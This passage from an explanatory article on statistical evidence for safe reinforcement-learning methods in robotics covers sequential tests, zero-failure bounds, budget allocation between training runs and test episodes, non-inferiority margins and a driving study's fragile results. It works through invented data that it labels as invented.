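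If the researchers plan six batches of five runs per method and test after each batch, the significance threshold for each test is 0.05/6 = 0.0083. The smallest possible p-value with five unpaired runs per method is 2/252 = 0.0079, so they can stop after the first batch only if every run of one method beats every run of the other.

Differences that large do occur. The AdaStop test, with a maximum of 30 runs per algorithm, separated Soft Actor-Critic from PPO on HalfCheetah after five runs each. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the test needed ten runs to separate Soft Actor-Critic from two other algorithms, and even 30 runs did not separate Soft Actor-Critic from PPO. Mathieu and colleagues describe those two as performing equally, but the test only failed to detect a difference between them.

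AdaStop's error guarantee is exact only for the hypothesis that both methods have the same distribution of results. A safety method that makes results more variable without changing the average could therefore produce a significant result. For a difference in means, the guarantee holds only approximately and only with large samples, so Mathieu and colleagues advise planning for at least 30 runs per method in total, even though the test may stop much sooner.

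### Early stopping in robot trials

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed a sequential test called N-SCORE for comparing two trained policies. Researchers can check the result after every pair of trials. Each policy gets a score between 0 and 1, and the method works like a series of bets on the new policy. The researcher starts with a stake of X = 1, and after each pair of trials multiplies it by

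1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)

where ξ is the fraction of the stake placed on the bet. The researcher concludes that the new policy is better once X reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% error rate. If the new policy is no better, the bets make no profit on average. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, then limits the chance that X will ever reach 20 to one in twenty, however often the researcher looks.

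For a safety constraint, an episode could score 1 if the robot stays safe and 0 if it violates the constraint. With ξ = 0.5, X grows by half when only the new policy stays safe and falls by half when only the old one does, so X passes 20 after eight wins without a loss. With ξ = 1, five wins are enough, but a single loss reduces X to zero permanently. N-SCORE uses the earlier results to choose a new ξ before each pair of trials.

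The guarantee requires bounded scores and independent trials under unchanging conditions, so a worn gripper or a change in lighting could invalidate it. The paper's main theorem describes the guarantee as a limit on the chance that the null hypothesis is true after the test rejects it, but the proof establishes a limit on how often the test rejects a true null hypothesis.

Snyder and colleagues applied N-SCORE to recorded trials from an earlier study of robot manipulation. The original plan had 500 trials across five physical tasks. N-SCORE would have needed 286 when it gave partial credit for completing part of a task, or 43% fewer. In simulation, it would have needed 598 of 2,000 trials, or 70% fewer. One of the five physical tasks and one of the five simulated tasks used all their trials without a decision. The size of the reduction also depends on the size of the original plan, and Snyder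 and colleagues call the choice of 50 physical trials per policy and task arbitrary.

Scoring each trial only as a success or failure reduced the savings to 22% and 26%. These figures are more relevant to violation rates, since an episode either violates the constraint or doesn't. Researchers could score the depth of each violation instead, but they would then be comparing average depths.

N-SCORE reduces the number of test trials a comparison needs, but not the number of training runs. In one of the paper's reinforcement-learning comparisons, it distinguished PPO from DDPG on HalfCheetah after eight episodes each. This shows which of the tested policies scores higher, but not whether PPO would score higher again after retraining.

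Researchers could train a new pair of policies for each bet and use their violation rates as the scores, but these rates often differ by only a few percentage points, so X grows very slowly. With the largest allowed bets, the five invented seeds would raise X from 1 to only 1.11. At that pace, reaching 20 would take about 140 pairs.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Researchers with a fixed budget have to choose between training more policies and testing each one more thoroughly. Suppose training a policy costs as much as k test episodes. With m training runs per method and N episodes per policy, each method then costs m(k + N). The variance of the mean paired difference is (B + W/N)/m, where B is the variance of the true difference between training seeds and W is the testing variance for one pair of episodes. For a fixed budget, this is smallest when

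N = √(k × W/B)

In the invented data, B is about 6.9 and W about 2,270 squared percentage points. If k is 1,000, which roughly matches a three-hour training run and ten-second episodes, the best N is about 570. The table shows what a budget worth 20,000 episodes per method could buy:

| Paired training runs | Episodes per policy | Standard error (points) | Half-width of 95% t interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
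| 18 | 100 | 1.28 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 250 | 1.00 | 2.1 |
| 13 | 500 | 0.94 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.96 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 1.24 | 3.4 |

Anything from 10 to 16 runs works almost equally well, so a rough estimate of B and W is good enough. Within that range, more runs are preferable because they also give a better estimate of the spread and more chances to see a bad policy.

Safer policies need more testing because violations are rarer. If violation rates are 100 times lower and vary between runs by the same proportion, W falls about 100-fold but B falls 10,000-fold, so the best N is ten times larger. Sequential tests can reduce the cost of trials on physical robots, leaving more money for training. But when the results determine when a test stops, the measured violation rate is biased, so researchers comparing training runs shouldn't treat it like a rate from a fixed number of trials.

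Evaluating each run more times also reduces the number of runs needed when each run's result is a noisy pass or fail. In Reveron-Fonseca's grid-world study, detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in the share of runs that acquired the task would take 93 paired seeds with one evaluation per run and 46 with three.

Claims about new environments also need enough different test scenes. On Reveron-Fonseca's fixed set of 64 maps, 21 paired seeds would be enough to estimate the gap in success rates to within 5 points. For maps outside that set, the same precision would take 178 paired seeds, and testing on more maps would be a far more efficient way to reach it.

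## What the statistics can support in a claim that a method is safer

Suppose the researchers in the invented comparison train 20 more seeds and the safety method's advantage becomes statistically significant. They might then write that their method "makes robots safer". This could mean several things, and a significant result supports only some of them.

### Five claims

The table lists five possible meanings, roughly from weakest to strongest.

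| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| These policies violated the constraint less in these tests | The recorded counts |
| The method lowers the violation rate on average | Several independent training runs per method, with a test or interval that treats each run as one observation |
| A typical run is safer | The same, but for the median |
| A newly trained policy will probably stay under a stated limit | Enough runs to bound the share that exceed the limit |
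| Severe events are rarer than a stated rate | A separate count of severe events, over many episodes and enough training runs |

A significant difference between paired means supports the claim about averages, but none of the claims below it. For example, suppose a baseline's policies have a 5% violation rate in two thirds of runs and a 40% rate in the rest, while a safety method's policies always have an 8% rate. With 30 paired seeds in these proportions, the mean difference is −8.7 points with a standard error of 3.1. A t-test gives p = 0.008, so the method clearly lowers the average violation rate.

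The median violation rate rises from 5% with the baseline to 8% with the safety method, so the typical run is less safe. If a customer requires a violation rate below 6%, two thirds of the baseline's policies qualify and none of the safety method's do. The violation rates also don't measure how severe the violations are.

Paired differences are especially poor predictors of how a new policy will behave, because pairing cancels whatever the two runs have in common. The paired difference for seed 5 is small because the baseline's policy was almost as bad as the safety method's, but a customer who receives the safety method's seed-5 policy still has a robot that breaks the constraint in 30% of episodes.

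### What a clean record shows

A claim that violations are rare often rests on tests in which none occurred. Suppose a policy has probability p of a violation in each episode. If the episodes are independent, the probability of n episodes without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, since a clean record would be even less likely with a higher p. Solving for p gives

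p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n. The same formula works for training runs if researchers define a bad run in advance, for example as one whose policy has a violation rate above 20%. Then n is the number of runs, and p is the share of new runs that would be bad.

| Clean observations, with no exceptions | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
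| 59 | 4.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

A policy with no violations in 1,000 episodes could therefore still have a violation rate of up to 0.30%. If a training method produces no bad runs in five, up to 45% of new runs could still be bad. That is just enough to say that a new run is more likely than not to be good. Ten runs without a bad one lower the bound to 26%, and it takes 59 to get below 5%.

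These bounds differ a little from the earlier Wilson intervals, which had upper limits of 0.38% for 1,000 clean episodes and 43% for five clean runs, because the Wilson formula is an approximation and those intervals were two-sided.

If some runs are bad, the upper bound is the highest p that gives at least a 5% chance of seeing that many bad runs or fewer. In the invented data, one of the safety method's five policies has a violation rate above 20%. The upper bound on p is therefore 66%, so these runs cannot show that a new policy's violation rate will probably stay at or below 20%.

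A per-episode bound also depends on how long an episode lasts. The quadrotor's loop takes about 2.1 seconds, so a quadrotor flying continuously would complete about 1,700 loops an hour. At a violation rate of 0.30% per loop, it would have about five violations an hour.

### Bounds for a single policy

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) gives bounds for a single policy that do not depend on the robot's complexity or the shape of the distribution of results. Its bound on the probability of failure uses the reasoning above. For the safety method's seed-1 policy, which had 80 violations in 1,000 episodes, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a violation is 9.6%.

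They also bound percentiles of a cost, which could be the depth of a violation. To bound the 95th percentile with 95% confidence, researchers need at least

ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4

episodes, or 59 in practice. With exactly 59, the bound is the largest cost observed. This works because all 59 costs would fall below the true 95th percentile with a probability of only 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. With 1,000 episodes, the largest observed cost is an upper bound on the 99.7th percentile.

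By the same argument, five training runs tell us little about how bad the worse runs can be. The safety method's highest violation rate in five runs was 30%. Even if we ignore testing noise, we can be 95% confident only that the 55th percentile of violation rates across its runs is at most 30%.

Bounding the average cost of the worst episodes is harder. Vincent and colleagues' bound requires knowing the highest possible cost in advance, because an accident too rare to appear in the tests could still have a high enough cost to account for most of the average. Researchers can cap the cost, but the bound then applies only to the capped cost.

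It is often simplest to define severe events in advance and count them separately. To show with 95% confidence that one policy has fewer than one severe event per 10,000 episodes, researchers need 29,956 episodes without any. That is about 18 hours of quadrotor loops, which is feasible in simulation but difficult on hardware. The result would also apply only to that policy. If severe events come mainly from the occasional bad training run, researchers have to train many more policies to find out how often they occur.

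The bounds assume that episodes are independent and that the simulator matches the conditions in which the robot will work. Any amount by which the real failure probability could exceed the simulated one has to be added to the bound. An allowance of one percentage point would raise the bound for 1,000 episodes without a failure from 0.30% to 1.30%, so most of the bound would come from the researchers' estimate of the simulator's accuracy.

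Choosing the policy that tested best also reduces confidence in its bound. Vincent and colleagues imagine testing 100 identical policies and choosing the one with the lowest bound. That policy looks better than it is because it was lucky in its tests. With ten policies, a bound with 95% confidence for each could have as little as 60% confidence for the one chosen. Restoring 95% confidence raises the bound for 1,000 clean episodes from 0.30% to 0.53%. Researchers can instead choose a policy first and then test it on new episodes.

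### A driving study with mixed results

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* shows that even ten training runs per method may give only fragile support for a claim about averages. Its method, VLM-Safe-RL, uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text description. During training, CLIP compares simulation images with descriptions of safe and unsafe driving, and the policy receives a small bonus based on the match with the safe descriptions. The baseline is PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that increases the penalty for unsafe behaviour when its average cost is over budget.

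The researchers compared the methods on three settings of a driving simulator and one task from Bullet Safety-Gym, in which a car must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The table shows the share of episodes that ended in a catastrophe, defined as a cost above 100.

| Setting | Training runs per method | Baseline (%) | VLM-Safe-RL (%) | 95% interval for the change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
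| Driving, easy | 3 | 14.0 | 32.7 | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| Driving, medium | 5 | 26.0 | 28.0 | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| Driving, hard | 10 | 31.6 | 19.4 | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Bullet | 6 | 13.2 | 12.7 | −3.1 to +1.9 |

The intervals come from resampling whole training runs separately for each method. On the hard setting, an unpaired t interval calculated from the published results of each run also excludes zero, ranging from −22.9 to −1.5. Pairing the runs by seed number would give an interval from −25.1 to +0.7, which includes zero. However, the two methods' results have a correlation of about −0.3 across the seeds, so there is no sign that a shared seed number made the runs alike, and the researchers' unpaired analysis is reasonable.

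The improvement on the hard setting is less convincing because it is one of four comparisons. Its unpaired t-test gives p ≈ 0.03, but a Holm correction for four settings would require at most 0.0125. On the easy setting, all three seeds did worse with VLM-Safe-RL. Three runs per method are too few to confirm that harm, but the results don't support a claim that the method is a general improvement. The hard setting has both the densest traffic and the largest map, so the study can't show that the method helps in dense traffic in particular.

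A second set of runs gives further reason for caution. The researchers trained five more policies per driving setting to test a different way of weighting CLIP's bonus, but later found that the change had not taken effect. These runs therefore had the same effective configuration as the first set. On the hard setting, the new runs had an average catastrophe rate of 27.6%, compared with 19.4% for the original ten. On the four seeds that both sets used, the rates differed by 11.5 points, almost as much as the 12.2-point improvement over the baseline.

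Such a gap is not surprising when catastrophe rates for individual runs range from 0% to 48%. The researchers conclude that the direction of the improvement is detectable but its size is imprecise. Even the direction becomes doubtful if all 15 runs are treated as runs of the same method. Their average catastrophe rate is 22.1%, which is 9.5 points below the baseline, but an approximate t interval for the difference goes from −21 to +2 points.

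Some of the improvement may also come from cars that barely drove. On the hard setting, 28.6% of VLM-Safe-RL's episodes had no safety cost and a return below 20, which suggests the car made little progress, compared with 5.2% of the baseline's episodes. Without these episodes, the catastrophe rates would be about 27% for VLM-Safe-RL and 33% for the baseline, so the gap would shrink from 12 percentage points to 6. This is only a rough check, because excluding episodes based on their results can introduce bias.

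A policy that stands still can have a violation rate of zero, so researchers need to report task performance alongside safety. In the study's racing task, an extreme case, none of the policies completed even the first of seven stages in 1,000 test episodes, and the methods whose cars travelled further generally had higher safety costs. The researchers therefore do not interpret lower costs on this task as safer driving.

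### When no increase is the claim

The medium and Bullet results show no detectable difference, but this doesn't mean the methods are equally safe. On the medium setting, the data are compatible with a reduction of 8.8 points or an increase of 14. With very few runs, a paper can report "no significant increase in violations" almost regardless of the truth. For example, a two-sided sign-flip test with five pairs cannot reach significance at the 5% level.

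A non-inferiority test is designed for this kind of claim. Before the experiment, researchers choose a margin, the largest increase in the violation rate they would accept. They then compute a 95% interval for the change and call the method "not inferior" only if the upper end is below the margin. A small or noisy experiment gives a wide interval, so it usually fails this test.

With a margin of 5 points, the medium setting would fail because its interval reaches +14.0, and Bullet would pass because its interval ends at +1.9. The study did not set a margin, so this example only illustrates the calculation. Researchers who choose a margin after seeing the interval can always choose one that their method passes.

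Percentile bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow with few runs, which makes a non-inferiority test too easy to pass. A t interval for the six Bullet runs per method goes from −3.7 to +2.7. With a margin of 2 points, the method would pass using the published interval but fail using the t interval.

Bullet's starting states can't be repeated, so the researchers tested each policy on 200 random episodes instead of matched ones. Chance differences between episodes should make a policy's catastrophe rate vary by about 2.4 points. The standard deviations between runs were 2.0 points for the baseline and 2.8 for VLM-Safe-RL, so testing noise alone could explain most of the spread. The unrepeatable starting states are therefore less of a problem here, because more test episodes would make the comparison more precise even without matching.

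Non-inferiority tests can need many runs. If two methods are equally safe and their paired differences vary as much as the invented ones, it would take about 20 paired seeds to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of 2 percentage points in the violation rate, and about 74 to rule out an increase of 1 point. The margin also has to suit the baseline's violation rate, because an increase of 2 points is modest if that rate is 15% but triples a rate of 1%.

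The test scenes also have to be hard enough. If they are so easy that neither method ever violates the constraint, the difference is zero and the new method passes whatever margin is chosen. Researchers therefore need scenes in which the baseline, or a policy known to be unsafe, sometimes violates the constraint.

### Reporting the worst policy and the worst breach

Yun and colleagues ran 10,000 test episodes per method and task, 1,000 for each of ten policies. They report the lowest safety rate of any seed and the largest violation in any episode, as well as averages. The table shows some of their results for the quadrotor and for a simulated vehicle that has to stay in its lane.

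| Task and method | Safe episodes (%) | Safe episodes, worst seed (%) | Largest violation (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, Soft Actor-Critic with a high penalty | 99.9 | 99.8 | 0.004 |
| Quadrotor, Constrained Policy Optimization | 70.0 | 0 | 2.41 |
| Lane keeping, model predictive shielding | 97.8 | 96.8 | 0.67 |
| Both tasks, the new method | 100 | 100 | 0 |

These columns contain information missing from the averages. For Soft Actor-Critic with a high penalty, the interquartile mean of the ten safety rates is 100%, although some episodes contained violations. With model predictive shielding, which switches to a backup controller when it predicts danger, the vehicle left the lane in about 2% of episodes. The largest deviation per episode averaged only 4 millimetres because most episodes had none, but in the worst episode the vehicle went 67 centimetres over the line.

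The new method had no violations in 10,000 episodes on either task. The upper bound on the violation rate is 0.30% for each of its ten quadrotor policies and 0.03% for the average across all ten. The evidence about a new training run is much weaker. Based only on ten runs without a violation, up to 26% of new policies might show one in the same 1,000-episode test.

The claim that new policies will be safe rests on a mathematical proof about the method's safety layer, which allows only actions after which a backup controller can still bring the robot back safely. If the proof's assumptions hold, every policy with this layer is safe, however training turns out. The ten runs therefore mainly test the software and the numerical approximations.

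The proof assumes that the equations of motion are known and contain no randomness, and that the controller updates fast enough. The simulation was built to match these equations, so the tests could not show how well the method works in wind or with a worn motor. The quadrotor started within 10 centimetres of the same point along each axis, and Yun and colleagues used only starting states from which the backup controller could keep it safe. The 0.30% bound applies to episodes that start this way.

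The paper also reports how closely each policy followed its target path, which shows that the new method did not stay safe simply by doing nothing. On the quadrotor task, the new method and three others, including a variant of it with a hand-designed backup controller, had no violations. Violation counts therefore cannot distinguish these four methods, but the new method had a typical position error of 0.59 metres, compared with 1.34 to 3.71 metres for the others.

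### When evidence of direction is enough

Researchers could object that these standards are too high for early work. A first paper on a new method mainly helps others decide whether to investigate it further. If its conclusion is wrong, they may waste only a few experiments. Most laboratories also could not meet a requirement of 59 training runs per method for large robot policies.

This is a good argument for publishing small studies, but not for drawing broad conclusions from them. A company might cite a claim that a method is safer to justify higher speeds or less human supervision, and a mistake could then injure someone. The driving study also shows that the direction of an effect can depend on the setting, so the direction found in a single experiment may be wrong for the setting in which a robot will work.

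For the invented data, a paper could say: "With five paired seeds, the average violation rate fell by 2.2 points, but the 95% interval includes an increase of up to 1.6 points." For the hard driving setting, a fair summary would be: "VLM-Safe-RL had a lower average catastrophe rate in ten runs per method, but a second set of runs showed a smaller improvement, and the rate was higher on the easy setting." These results give other researchers a reason to continue, but they don't support calling either method "safe" or saying that it "prevents" violations.

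A paper can also present a method as promising and state which experiment would test it next. For VLM-Safe-RL, that could mean training both methods with new seeds on the hard setting, fixing a minimum for task progress in advance, and testing the policies on roads not available during training.

### Conditions that nobody tested

A bootstrap resamples only recorded outcomes. If all the tests took place on dry floors, every resample contains only dry-floor episodes, and the interval gives no information about wet ones. Training with more seeds does not help, because it only adds more policies tested on dry floors. In the driving study, the test scenes came from the pool used for training, so the results do not show how the policies would drive on new roads.

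It is also hard to guess which changes will matter. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, changed the colours in five simulated manipulation tasks and tested each policy 1,000 times before and after the change. Recolouring the can and floor in one task sharply reduced performance, as did recolouring a square part in another. Recolouring the cube in a lifting task made little difference.

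They also tested a real robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. The table held no other objects during training. When they added objects that were not red, the robot succeeded in 38 of 50 trials. With another red object in view, it succeeded in only 4 of 50, often because it failed to grasp the cup. The 95% lower bounds on the success rate were 64% and 3.5%. The first bound was a sound estimate for a table without other red objects, but it could not be used to predict how the robot would perform with a second red object in view.

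Vincent and colleagues therefore recommend testing policies directly in each new environment. They also advise researchers to decide before the first trial how many trials to run and how to choose the starting conditions.
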